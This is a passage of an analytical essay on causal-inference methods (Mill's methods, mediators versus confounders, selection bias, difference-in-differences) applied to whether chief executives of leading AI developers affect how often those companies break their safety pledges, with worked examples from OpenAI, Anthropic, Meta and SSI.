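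### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out several rules for finding causes by elimination. Two of them are still common in studies that compare a few countries or companies.

The method of agreement looks for the one circumstance shared by all cases with the same outcome. MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) illustrates it with four students who turn up at the nurse's office. They ate different lunches, but all of them had coleslaw, so the coleslaw is the suspected cause. The method of difference compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it, where the two differ in only one other circumstance. If a fifth student ate everything the first did except the coleslaw and stayed well, the evidence that the coleslaw made the others sick is much stronger.

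The method of agreement makes competition a suspect in the general retreat from pause pledges, but it can't separate competition from the other things the developers have in common. The four developers that weakened their pledges differ in leaders, money and corporate form, and all face intense competition. They also share a home country (counting Google as DeepMind's home) and a stock market whose investors are excited about AI, and they weakened their pledges within the same few years. Any of these could also help explain the retreat.

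Mill's method of difference requires a pair of cases with only one difference. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the best available pair, but they differ in at least four ways. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, both companies work almost entirely on AI, and Anthropic has scored higher than OpenAI in every edition of the AI Safety Index. But the two have different leaders and different customers, and they also differ in who oversees them and how badly they need money. Mowshowitz estimates that when Anthropic filed to go public, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

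The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon also points out in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that Mill meant the method of difference mainly for experiments, in which someone can remove the suspected cause and put it back. Nobody can do that with an AI developer's leadership, for example by putting Amodei in charge of OpenAI for a year. Sekhon argues that social scientists who claim to use the method of difference are often using the method of agreement twice, once on cases with the outcome and once on cases without it, which is much weaker.

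*The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (Kurzman, 2025) shows that Mill explicitly rejected the two methods for social questions like this one. Mill wrote that people who argued that way about the prosperity of nations should be "sent back to learn the elements" of an easy physical science.

### Lieberson's objections and the replies

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson made the best-known modern case against these methods in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991). He argues that studies using them on a few cases must assume that causes always produce their effects, that there are no measurement errors, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes do not interact. He thinks social life normally violates all four assumptions.

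AI developers' breach records seem hard to compare. A breach can depend on luck, such as whether a test finishes before a launch date. Measurement is also unreliable, as the disagreements between Wang and colleagues' two scorers show. And one developer might break promises because of its leader, while another does so because it is running out of money.

The worst problem here may be that leadership and incentives interact. Suppose two developers have equally careless leaders, but only one developer has a rival about to launch, and only that developer breaks its promise. Someone using the method of difference would attribute the breach to the rival's launch and rule out leadership, because both developers had careless leaders. But if a careful leader would have kept the promise despite the launch, careless leadership was also part of the cause.

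Savolainen defended Mill's methods against these four objections in *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples* (1994). Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue instead that the critics misunderstand what case studies are for. Comparative historians want to explain why particular outcomes happened in particular cases, whereas statisticians want the average effect of a cause across many cases. Comparative historians therefore rely heavily on process tracing, which means following the evidence on how each outcome came about.

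Mahoney and Terrie also reject the charge that these researchers bias their findings by choosing cases based on their outcomes. That bias arises when someone generalises from a sample to a larger population, so it does not apply when the cases studied are the whole population, as the six leading developers arguably are. With so few, a researcher can also check each measurement by hand, which would be impossible with 600.

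This is a good defence of studying the developers closely, but a weaker one of comparing them in a table. Even the defenders get much of their evidence from inside each case. A careful history may explain why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, but Lieberson's objections still apply to whether worried leaders generally keep more promises, because that is a question about average effects.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart called this problem "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. He came to see two solutions, according to adambrown.info's *Lijphart comparative politics and the comparative method*: add cases, or reduce the variables by choosing very similar cases. Adding cases is possible here, because at least twelve companies have published safety frameworks. If they split six and six, there are 924 ways to choose six of the twelve, so a perfect match would have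 a p-value of about 0.001. But the extra companies are mostly smaller or further from the frontier, so they face different pressures. Comparing only OpenAI and Anthropic holds more constant, but leaves just two cases.

### What the comparison can refute

Comparing a few developers can refute the claim that a factor is always enough for a good record, or that it is always needed for one. One developer that has the factor and a bad record disproves the first claim, and one that has a good record without the factor disproves the second. Several strong claims about AI developers fail in this way.

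| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A leader who takes catastrophe seriously is always enough to protect a pause pledge | Amodei takes it seriously, and Anthropic weakened its pledge |
| Being a public benefit corporation is always enough to protect a pause pledge | Anthropic is one |
| A rich existing business is always enough to protect a pause pledge | Google and Meta live on advertising, and both weakened theirs |
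| Competition is always enough to make developers break their reporting promises | Anthropic met all seven public-reporting indicators |
| An unusual corporate form is always needed for good public reporting | Google met six of the seven, one more than OpenAI |

The counterexamples on pause pledges are fairly reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. The counterexamples on reporting depend on how Wang and colleagues scored the documents.

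Worried leaders may still make a retreat less likely, even though Anthropic retreated under one. Sekhon gives a similar example from research on revolutions. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats help to cause revolutions, and the political scientist Barbara Geddes replied with data that included counterexamples. The counterexamples are compelling if Skocpol meant that threats always lead to revolution, or that revolutions never happen without one. But in the same data, revolutions were more likely where there was a threat, which supports a weaker version of Skocpol's claim. Testing the weaker claim about AI leaders means comparing how often pledges survive under worried leaders and under others, and two or three developers of each kind are too few to estimate either rate.

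A lack of exceptions in the comparison is also only weak evidence for a claim. For example, no developer whose chief executive can outvote all other shareholders has ever scored higher than a D+ on the AI Safety Index, but that pattern is based on only two developers, Meta and xAI.

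## Deciding what to hold constant when leaders choose their own circumstances

Zuckerberg and Musk chose to set up their companies so that they can outvote all their other shareholders, and that control may well affect how the companies behave. Many of the other pressures in the incentive explanation also came from leaders' choices. Holding all the pressures constant therefore removes some of the leaders' own influence from the estimate, but holding none of them constant gives leaders credit or blame for pressures they inherited.

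### How leaders and circumstances come to match

Founders choose a corporate form, investors and products, often before the company has made any safety commitments. In STVP's *Corporate structure for ethical AI* (2024), a recording from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an audience member asks what Anthropic owes its investors, given its mission of making safe AI, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, replies that it became a public benefit corporation "exactly for this reason". The form gives directors legal latitude, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but doesn't oblige them to put safety first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the founders wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit, and that they added the trust, which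 picks most of the board. This structure probably puts off investors who want quick returns, so the choice of form also influences who funds the company.

Boards and investors choose leaders who suit a strategy they already have. Microsoft had its corporate form, its business customers and its stake in OpenAI before it hired Suleyman in 2024. Investors can also help keep a leader in place, as they did after OpenAI's board fired Altman. If a board expects a commercial race and considers only candidates who enjoy competing, the company may break the same promises whichever candidate it hires.

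Staff also choose where to work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman and in June 2024 launched his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) (Hetzner, 2024). Such moves can change two companies' records at once. Suppose ten employees who would have objected to rushed launches leave developer A for developer B. A's record gets worse and B's gets better, although neither chief executive has done anything differently that year. The wider gap is partly the leaders' doing if the ten moved because of who runs the two companies, but not if they moved for better pay.

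A chief executive may also help choose the board that can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Altman was one of eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the company he runs, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### When corporate form is a confounder and when it is a mediator

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. To decide whether to hold corporate form constant, a researcher has to know whether the arrow points from the leader to the form or the other way.

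If the company's form came first, it affects both the breach record and who leads the company, because it determines who picks the chief executive. The form is then a confounder, and the researcher should compare leaders whose companies have the same form. If the leader came first and chose the form, the form is a mediator, because the leader's choice of form affects the record. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, advise controlling for common causes but not for mediators when measuring a cause's whole effect, since controlling for a mediator blocks part of that effect.

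A primer for physics education researchers, *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), shows how much the choice of what to hold constant can change an estimate. In its example, a cause has a direct effect of 0.35 on an outcome. It also has an indirect effect through a mediator, whose two links have strengths of 0.2 and 0.65, which adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. A regression that leaves out the mediator gives the total effect, 0.48, while one that includes it gives only the direct effect, 0.35.

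Dario Amodei and six co-founders chose Anthropic's corporate form, which makes it look like a mediator. But the founders already shared a worry about AI that probably influenced both that choice and the choice of Amodei as chief executive. If another of the seven had taken the job, Anthropic might well have had the same form and the same trust. The form is therefore mostly background when comparing Amodei with one of his co-founders, but a mediator when comparing him with a technology executive who would have set up an ordinary company.

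Altman and Musk were among the people who founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the year Altman became chief executive. In a May 2025 letter to employees (OpenAI 2025), Altman gave two reasons for changing the structure again. The first was that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. The second was that OpenAI's existing cap on investors' profits had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most tasks).

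Altman could not act entirely as he wished, however. After discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's board decided that the nonprofit should keep control. The nonprofit can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that followed the restructuring. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest.

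The resulting structure reflects Altman's preferences, the company's need for money and what state officials would accept. Holding it constant removes part of the influence of each. Pressure from the attorneys general is easier to handle, because it influenced the structure but presumably not the choice of chief executive. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a cause of this kind does not bias the estimate and may make it more precise. Anyone who succeeds Altman will inherit the whole structure, so in their case it will be a possible confounder.

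xAI has been a benefit corporation, an ordinary company and a division of SpaceX, all under Musk. Here the form is mainly a mediator. Since the leader stayed the same, the changes might seem to offer a way to measure what the form does by itself. But xAI stopped being a benefit corporation in May 2024, the month in which it signed the Seoul commitments, so it has almost no earlier record to compare. Altman's letter was still listing it as a public benefit corporation a year later, so researchers should date each change of form from legal filings and not from what people in the industry say.

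Corporate form is a confounder for Suleyman at Microsoft and largely a mediator for Amodei and Musk, but a regression with a single variable for corporate form has to treat it the same way for all three. It is better to hold constant only the circumstances that existed when each leader took over. For Nadella, that means Microsoft as it was in 2014, including its products, shareholders and board, while for a founder there is almost nothing to hold constant because the company did not yet exist.

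### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a leader includes everything the leader changes on the way to the record, such as the products, the investors and the corporate form. The direct effect is what remains when those stay fixed. In symbols, for leaders A and B:

*total effect = breaches(A, circumstances A would choose) − breaches(B, circumstances B would choose)*

*direct effect in circumstances c = breaches(A, c) − breaches(B, c)*

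*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives two examples in which the effect to estimate depends on the question. In a case about sex discrimination in hiring, the court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision about a man with the same qualifications. This is a direct effect, which excludes any influence of sex on the qualifications themselves. In the second example, a drug gives patients headaches, and many of them take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The total effect measures whether the drug helps patients with their present habits. Deciding whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during the treatment requires the drug's direct effect with aspirin and without it.

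An investor choosing between two founders needs to know each founder's total effect, because the investor will get the founder together with whatever company the founder builds. A board replacing the chief executive of an established developer needs something closer to the direct effect, at least for the first year or two, because the new chief executive inherits the products and the investors. After that, the new chief executive may begin to change them. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), a guide for researchers, likewise says that controlling for a mediator is a mistake when estimating a total effect but may be appropriate when estimating a direct one.

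A leadership effect compares two leaders in the same circumstances, which makes it a direct effect. But we have to specify when the circumstances are the same. Suppose leaders A and B start the year in the same circumstances, then B sells the consumer business in March and keeps every promise afterwards. If we hold only the starting circumstances constant, the comparison counts the sale in B's favour. If we hold circumstances constant all year, the comparison excludes the effect of the sale.

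### An example with invented numbers

Suppose developers sell either consumer or enterprise products, and those selling consumer products break more promises because they launch more often and more hastily. The table shows breaches per year for each combination of leader and product.

| Invented breaches per year | Consumer products | Enterprise products |
|---|---|---|
| Incautious leader | 3.0 | 1.5 |
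| Cautious leader | 2.5 | 1.0 |

A cautious leader prevents half a breach a year in either market. Moving from consumer to enterprise products prevents one and a half breaches a year, whoever is in charge.

Suppose that every cautious leader picks enterprise products and every incautious leader picks consumer products. Companies with incautious leaders have 3.0 breaches and companies with cautious leaders have 1.0. Of that 2.0 gap, 0.5 is the direct effect of leadership and 1.5 comes from the products. Researchers can't recover this split from the data, which are consistent with very different ones, because they never observe a cautious leader in consumer products or an incautious leader in enterprise products.

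| What might be true | Cautious leader, consumer (unseen) | Incautious leader, enterprise (unseen) | Direct effect of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 fewer breaches |
| Only leaders matter | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 fewer breaches |
| Only products matter | 3.0 | 1.0 | None |

More data of the same kind would not help. A hundred cautious leaders in enterprise products and a hundred incautious ones in consumer products would still leave the same two cells empty, although the averages in the other two would be very precise.

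A few exceptions would help a lot. Suppose there are four leaders of each type, and one of each type goes against the pattern. The cautious leaders now average (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 2.5) ÷ 4 = 1.375 breaches, and the incautious ones average (3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 1.5) ÷ 4 = 2.625. The gap of 1.25 is still much larger than the direct effect, but each market now has leaders of both types, so comparing them within each market gives the correct answer of 0.5. However, that answer depends heavily on two unusual companies, which may be unusual in other ways.

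The leaders' share of the 2.0 gap also depends on why they chose their products. If cautious leaders chose enterprise products because they were cautious, the total effect of caution is the full 2.0. If they chose them because a rival already dominated the consumer market, 1.5 of the gap comes from competitive position and only 0.5 from the leaders. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and both reasons are plausible, since ChatGPT was already well known when Anthropic began selling Claude. Documents from the time of the decision might help distinguish between the two reasons, but the breach record cannot.

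The direct effect of caution may differ between the two markets. If business customers punished broken promises so severely that even an incautious leader had only 1.0 breaches in enterprise products, caution would make no difference there but a difference of 0.5 breaches in consumer products. An estimate from one market would then be wrong for the other.

OpenAI may be starting to provide one of the missing real-world cases. Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) reports that businesses now bring in most of the company's revenue, so its product mix has shifted while Altman has remained chief executive. Comparing OpenAI's record before and after the shift holds the chief executive constant and varies the products. The comparison is far from clean, because Brockman was running daily operations by August 2026 and the company still has an enormous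 consumer product.

### Why direct effects are hard to measure

If boards chose their chief executives by lottery, researchers could measure total effects fairly easily, because cautious and incautious leaders would on average start with similar companies. Direct effects would still be hard to measure. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, point out that researchers who can randomize the cause often cannot randomize the mediator. For example, a company short of cash might chase consumer growth and also skip safety tests. If nobody measured its finances, comparing leaders within consumer companies would mix the effects of leaders with the effects of cash. Ding and VanderWeele's method gives limits on how far an unmeasured factor could shift the estimates of direct and indirect effects.

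The problem gets worse when the leader also chooses the other factor. Suppose a founder picks patient investors, who let the company build an enterprise business slowly and who also tolerate a delayed launch. Ignoring the investors would make enterprise products look safer than they are, but holding the investors constant would remove part of the founder's effect.

According to *Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders* (2019), researchers generally cannot determine the natural direct effect in this situation. That effect compares two leaders while keeping each company's products as they would have been under one of them. The paper instead uses an average, replacing each company's own products with a random draw from the products that leaders of a given type choose. This is a reasonable substitute with hundreds of companies, but six developers provide too few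 leaders of each type to establish what they would typically choose.

### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Leaders' choices also affect which companies are available to compare. A well-known argument holds that only companies that maximise profit can remain among the leading developers. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only big technology companies and large investors can pay for it, and they will not spend billions on a model that a chief executive might decline to release on moral grounds. A safety-minded developer must therefore behave like any other company, or its backers will move their money to a rival. According to this argument, unusual corporate forms survive only because they have not yet got in the way of profits. The favourite example is OpenAI, whose board took Altman back in 2023 after Microsoft offered to hire him and his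 staff.

If this is right, we can learn little about leaders in general by comparing the leading developers, because the leaders who would have kept their promises no matter what have already dropped out. Those who remain would behave alike, so a small leadership effect among them would not be surprising.

Selection can also make leadership appear to affect breaches when it doesn't. Imagine eight companies, four with cautious leaders and four without. Half of each group is well funded. Well-funded companies have one breach a year and poorly funded ones have three, whoever leads them. But cautious leaders delay launches, so their two poorly funded companies fall behind and leave the frontier.

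| Invented companies | Breaches per year | Still at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader, well funded (2) | 1 | Yes |
| Cautious leader, poorly funded (2) | 3 | No |
| Incautious leader, well funded (2) | 1 | Yes |
| Incautious leader, poorly funded (2) | 3 | Yes |

Among the six survivors, companies with cautious leaders average one breach a year and the others average two. The gap exists because the only cautious companies left are well funded, not because caution prevents breaches. Cinelli and colleagues likewise warn that controlling for a variable in a regression can create a false link if both the suspected cause and a hidden factor influence that variable. The bias can also go the other way. If cautious leaders survive only by agreeing to compromises, caution will look less useful among the survivors than it would among all companies.

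If the survival argument is right, leading developers will give up promises that cost them money. The retreat from pause pledges fits that prediction well, as do later events. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that well-funded companies in several countries stop at the same time, and none committed to moving first. Mowshowitz likewise interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow the frontier on its own.

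The argument is weaker at explaining differences between the surviving companies. Anthropic got a C+ on the AI Safety Index and xAI got an F, a wide gap for companies under the same pressure to maximise profit. A defender can reply that safety attracts customers, especially businesses, so each company does as much safety work as is profitable. Good grades don't rule this out, but a developer giving up money for safety and still staying at the frontier would.

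Anthropic has come closest. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. It was nevertheless profitable when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and there is no sign that its backers deserted it. But the contract may have been small for a company of its size, and other customers may value a reputation for principle.

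Altman's decision in September 2026 to put OpenAI's stock-market listing on hold looks similar. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reports that Altman wanted to put AI safety and alignment first. But OpenAI has also had trouble finding investors. A company that would struggle to sell its shares gives up little by waiting, so this case is weak evidence either way.

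Leaders' beliefs, at least, have not converged. Amodei has expressed far more worry about catastrophe than Zuckerberg, yet Amodei's company is at the front and Zuckerberg's is behind. This contradicts the version of the argument that says worried leaders must be weeded out at the frontier. A narrower version can still hold, in which worried leaders can stay if they don't act alone on their worries when doing so would require a very large sacrifice. Leaders could still matter a good deal under that version, since many commitments, such as publishing a report on time, require little sacrifice.

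### Companies with almost no record

Sutskever's SSI is a test of the claim that backers insist on profit. Its founders said safe superintelligence was the only product they planned. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a company with no revenue, no plan to sell AI products soon and 33 people listed as staff on LinkedIn. SSI had nevertheless raised $7 billion by July 2026. That month the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake, which SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

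SSI's funding shows that investors are willing to back a leader who puts off selling anything. But they may still expect large profits later, and Nvidia also gets SSI's help in developing its computing platforms. SSI hasn't yet shown that it can match the leading developers. Its funding therefore doesn't show that a company can refuse profits for good and stay at the frontier.

SSI has too little on record for a study to calculate its breach rate. Sutskever founded it a month after the Seoul summit, so it was not among the sixteen signatories. It has released no model, so no promise about releases could have fallen due, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade it. Yet the decision not to sell products may have prevented more breaches than anything a cautious chief executive does in the week before a launch. If so, every comparison of the six developers omits one of the largest total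 effects of any leader in the industry.

Researchers cannot yet tell whether Sutskever is better at keeping promises or has just made fewer of them. SSI keeps its research secret and publishes no models, so outsiders have little chance to find out how carefully it works. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close, but researchers cannot separate the two explanations until SSI publishes a commitment and an event triggers it.

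## Comparing a developer before and after a change of leader

A change of leader can help separate a leader's effect on a developer's record from the company's, which a comparison of six developers cannot do. Researchers can compare the developer's record under one leader with its record under the next, and anything permanent about the company is the same under both.

### What the comparison removes

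Take a developer's record in the year after a change of leader and subtract its record in the year before. In the simple model that adds up the causes of a record, the developer's part is the same in both years and cancels out:

*change in record = change of leader + change of year + change in circumstances + change in luck*

A second subtraction removes the effect of the year. Imagine a developer with five breaches in the year before a new chief executive arrives and two in the year after. Over the same period, developers that kept their chief executives go from an average of four breaches to an average of three, perhaps because of a new law. The law would probably have prevented one breach at the first developer too, so the new leader gets credit for only two of the three:

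*(2 − 5) − (3 − 4) = −2*

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that if the old leader had stayed, the developer's breach record would have changed by as much as the other developers' records did. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can compare the trends from before the change. If the developer was already improving faster than the others, researchers using this method will credit the new leader with an improvement that was already under way.

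Neither subtraction removes the effects of other changes at the developer that coincide with the change of leader. Suppose a board decides to move from consumer products to business customers, and hires a chief executive who has sold to businesses before. Launches become less hasty and breaches fall. In the comparison, the whole fall counts as an effect of the new chief executive, although the board chose the strategy first and would otherwise have hired someone else to carry it out.

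It can also be hard to say where one leader's record ends and the next begins. A model launched a month after the change went through most of its testing under the previous leader. Researchers can leave out the first few months, but they should decide how many to exclude before they look at the breaches.

### Why the reason for a departure matters

Boards tend to dismiss leaders after bad years, which are partly bad luck. Suppose a developer averages two breaches a year, whoever runs it, but the number varies by chance from zero to five. After a year with five breaches, the board dismisses the chief executive. The expected number for the next year is still two, so the successor appears to have prevented three. Comparing the developer with others doesn't correct this error, because the others weren't chosen for having had a bad year.

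An exogenous departure avoids the problem because the leader leaves for a reason unrelated to the company's policies or results, such as illness, so the timing doesn't depend on how the company was doing. More generally, after reviewing 87 studies in *Natural Experiments in Leadership Research*, Sieweke and Santoni (2020) write that accidental events can stand in for an experiment if the organisations had no advance information about them and neither the incentive nor the ability to choose whether they were affected. A board's decision to dismiss its chief executive meets none of these conditions.

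Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that the reason for a departure makes a large difference. They followed listed US companies. An earlier version of the study, which Small (2011) posted in summary as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007. A departure counted as exogenous if the chief executive died, had health problems or, in some of the tests, retired in the normal way. Any company's policies vary from year to year, so they tested whether policies such as investment, debt and asset growth changed more than usual.

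Policies did not change by an unusually large amount after exogenous departures, but they did after other departures. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests boards wanted a new direction and picked someone likely to take it.

Fee and colleagues think that these hand-picked successors did cause some of the changes, so the result is not evidence that leaders are irrelevant. But the board wanted change before it picked the successor, so a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect. If an AI developer's record improved after a dismissal, it might be because its board had begun to care about the promises.

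Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used hospital records to identify when the chief executives of 12,753 Danish companies were ill between 1996 and 2012, and compared each company's results in those years with its results in other years under the same chief executive. A ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by 5.8 percent, or half a percentage point. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

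Nobody has to change jobs in this comparison, so it avoids most of the problems with departures. But running a failing company could make someone ill with stress, so the researchers repeated the test with only those illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and the effect remained. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay, so even short stays meant long absences. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

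### Reconciling the two studies

Bennedsen and colleagues compare a company under its chief executive with the same company while that person is temporarily absent, whereas Fee and colleagues compare one chief executive with the next. A company can do worse with nobody in charge and still perform about the same under either of two competent people. A leadership effect is also a difference between two leaders, so Fee and colleagues' comparison is closer to what a study of breach records needs.

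The Danish companies were also vastly smaller than AI developers. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, reports average annual sales of only about $25 million. The chief executive of a company that size probably makes many more decisions in person than the head of a large listed one. But the published study found bigger effects in fast-growing companies, in industries with highly educated staff and where power was concentrated, and AI developers fit all three descriptions.

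Leaders may also matter a great deal without changing the average. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed US companies, 152 of them sudden. On average, share prices fell by only about 1 percent in the four days around a sudden death. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13 percent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 percent. Average operating results also hardly changed, although individual companies did much better or much worse than before.

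Fee and colleagues had looked for this kind of spread and found nothing unusual. However, they had only 109 deaths, by Jenter and colleagues' count, and combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues also found no unusual spread in performance after deaths that followed an illness. A long illness gives the company time to prepare. It also gives the chief executive some choice about when to step down, so the timing is not entirely accidental.

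The sudden deaths of founders who were still chief executive moved share prices the most. Prices fell by an average of 5.9 percent when the founder was young and rose by an average of 7.0 percent when the founder was old. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad judgement. Four of the six leading AI developers have a founder as chief executive, so the average result for hired managers may be a poor guide to them.

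Averaging across several changes of leader at AI developers could hide the leaders' effects, because rises and falls in breaches cancel out. Suppose breaches rise by two at one developer, fall by two at another and stay the same at a third. The average change is zero, although leaders may have mattered at two of the three. Researchers need to look at the size of each change as well as the average, or predict beforehand whether each new leader will increase or reduce breaches.

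These studies measured profits, investment and share prices, so they are weak evidence about broken promises. A chief executive might have little influence over the company's debt, which also depends on lenders, but a lot over whether to delay a launch for a safety test.

### Changes of leader at the leading developers

No leading developer has lost a chief executive to death, illness or ordinary retirement since the safety commitments began. The leadership changes since then were either deliberate or below the level of chief executive.

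| Date | Change | Reason | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board removed Altman, who returned after five days | The board's decision | Most of the directors who had removed Altman left |
| 2024 | Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman to run its AI business | The company's strategy | New AI division |
| Mid-2025 | Alexandr Wang took charge of AI at Meta | Disappointing models | New division, new staff, much higher spending |
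| July 2026 | Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product and business, stepped down | Chronic illness | The head of safety systems left, and Greg Brockman was running daily operations by August |

Altman's removal is the only change of chief executive in the table, but it provides little evidence about leadership effects. He was gone for five days, which is hardly long enough for a commitment to fall due. OpenAI had also made its White House commitments only four months earlier, so there is not much of a record from before. Altman was chief executive both before and after November 2023, but the board with the power to dismiss him had changed, so comparing the two periods is useful for studying boards rather than leaders.

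Suleyman's arrival at Microsoft was not exogenous either, and there are no AI Safety Index scores from before or after it to compare.

Simo's exit comes closest to an exogenous departure, because Simo reportedly stepped down to recover from a chronic illness (*OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery*, dpa-AFX, 2026). But such a departure isolates a leader's effect only if little else changes at the same time. In the same month Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024, left after a reorganisation that put the safety and research teams under a single vice president (*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan, 2026). Any change in OpenAI's record in the second half of 2026 could be due to Simo's absence, the reorganisation or Brockman's wider role.

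The reorganisation was the second in less than two years to put OpenAI's safety organisation under a research lead, so it fits an older pattern and was probably not a response to Simo's illness. Its effects are still hard to separate from those of Simo's leaving. Simo ran products, not safety, so any effect of leaving would have to come through decisions such as how many products to launch and how quickly.

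### Meta before and after Alexandr Wang

Meta offers the best data, although its change of leader was deliberate. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began asking for advice after Llama 4, Meta's newest family of models, had a lukewarm reception. Witman describes a call with Wang, the co-founder of the AI company Scale AI, followed two days later by a memo on what Wang would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Meta's direction and prepared to rebuild the team from scratch. Wang then took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

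Zuckerberg remained chief executive throughout, so a comparison can measure at most the difference between Wang and the executives who ran AI at Meta before him. Even that is partly due to Zuckerberg, who chose Wang and approved the money.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the only regular measure that covers the change. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Meta a score of 1.10, and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it 1.32. Of the eight companies in both editions, Meta was the only one whose score rose.

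A placebo test shows how unusual that is. The researcher pretends that each of the other seven companies also changed its leader, calculates the change in each company's score, and checks where Meta ranks. Meta ranks first of eight. If Wang's arrival made no difference and every company was equally likely to rank first, Meta would rank first one time in eight. That gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with eight companies.

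The other seven scores fell by an average of 0.22, so the difference in differences is 0.44 in Meta's favour. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, which is 0.44 below the average change among its seven peers. Two of the eight developers therefore differ from their peers by at least 0.44 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.25.

A bigger problem is that this comparison starts too late. The winter edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, when Wang had been in charge for about four months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) is a better baseline, because its evidence ended on 24 June 2025, before Meta announced the new division.

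| Change in score by Summer 2026 | From Winter 2025 | From Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | +0.26 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | +0.25 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Anthropic | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.58 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | – |
| *Meta's rank* | *1st of 8* | *Joint 1st of 7* |

With the earlier baseline, Meta and Z.ai tie for the largest rise, and rounding could account for the small gap between them and Google DeepMind. Two of the seven companies, including Meta itself, rose at least as much as Meta did, so the p-value is 2/7, or about 0.29. The difference in differences drops to 0.22, and to 0.10 if the comparison leaves out xAI, whose sharp fall lowers the average of the others.

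Meta had also been improving before Wang arrived. Its score rose from 0.65 in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, in December 2024, to 1.06 in Summer 2025. That gain of 0.41 was larger than Meta's total gain over the following year. Between the two editions, Meta published its first safety framework, and its grade in that domain went from an F to a D+. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI gained more over the same months, so Meta wasn't improving unusually fast.

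Meta's score rose by only 0.04 in Wang's first months and by 0.22 in the next edition. This could be a delayed effect of the change in leadership, since a new executive may need time. But nobody specified the delay in advance, and an analyst who is free to choose it can credit almost any rise to almost any new executive.

### What else changed at Meta

The grades for each domain help to narrow down the possible causes of the rise.

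| Meta's grades | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D+ |

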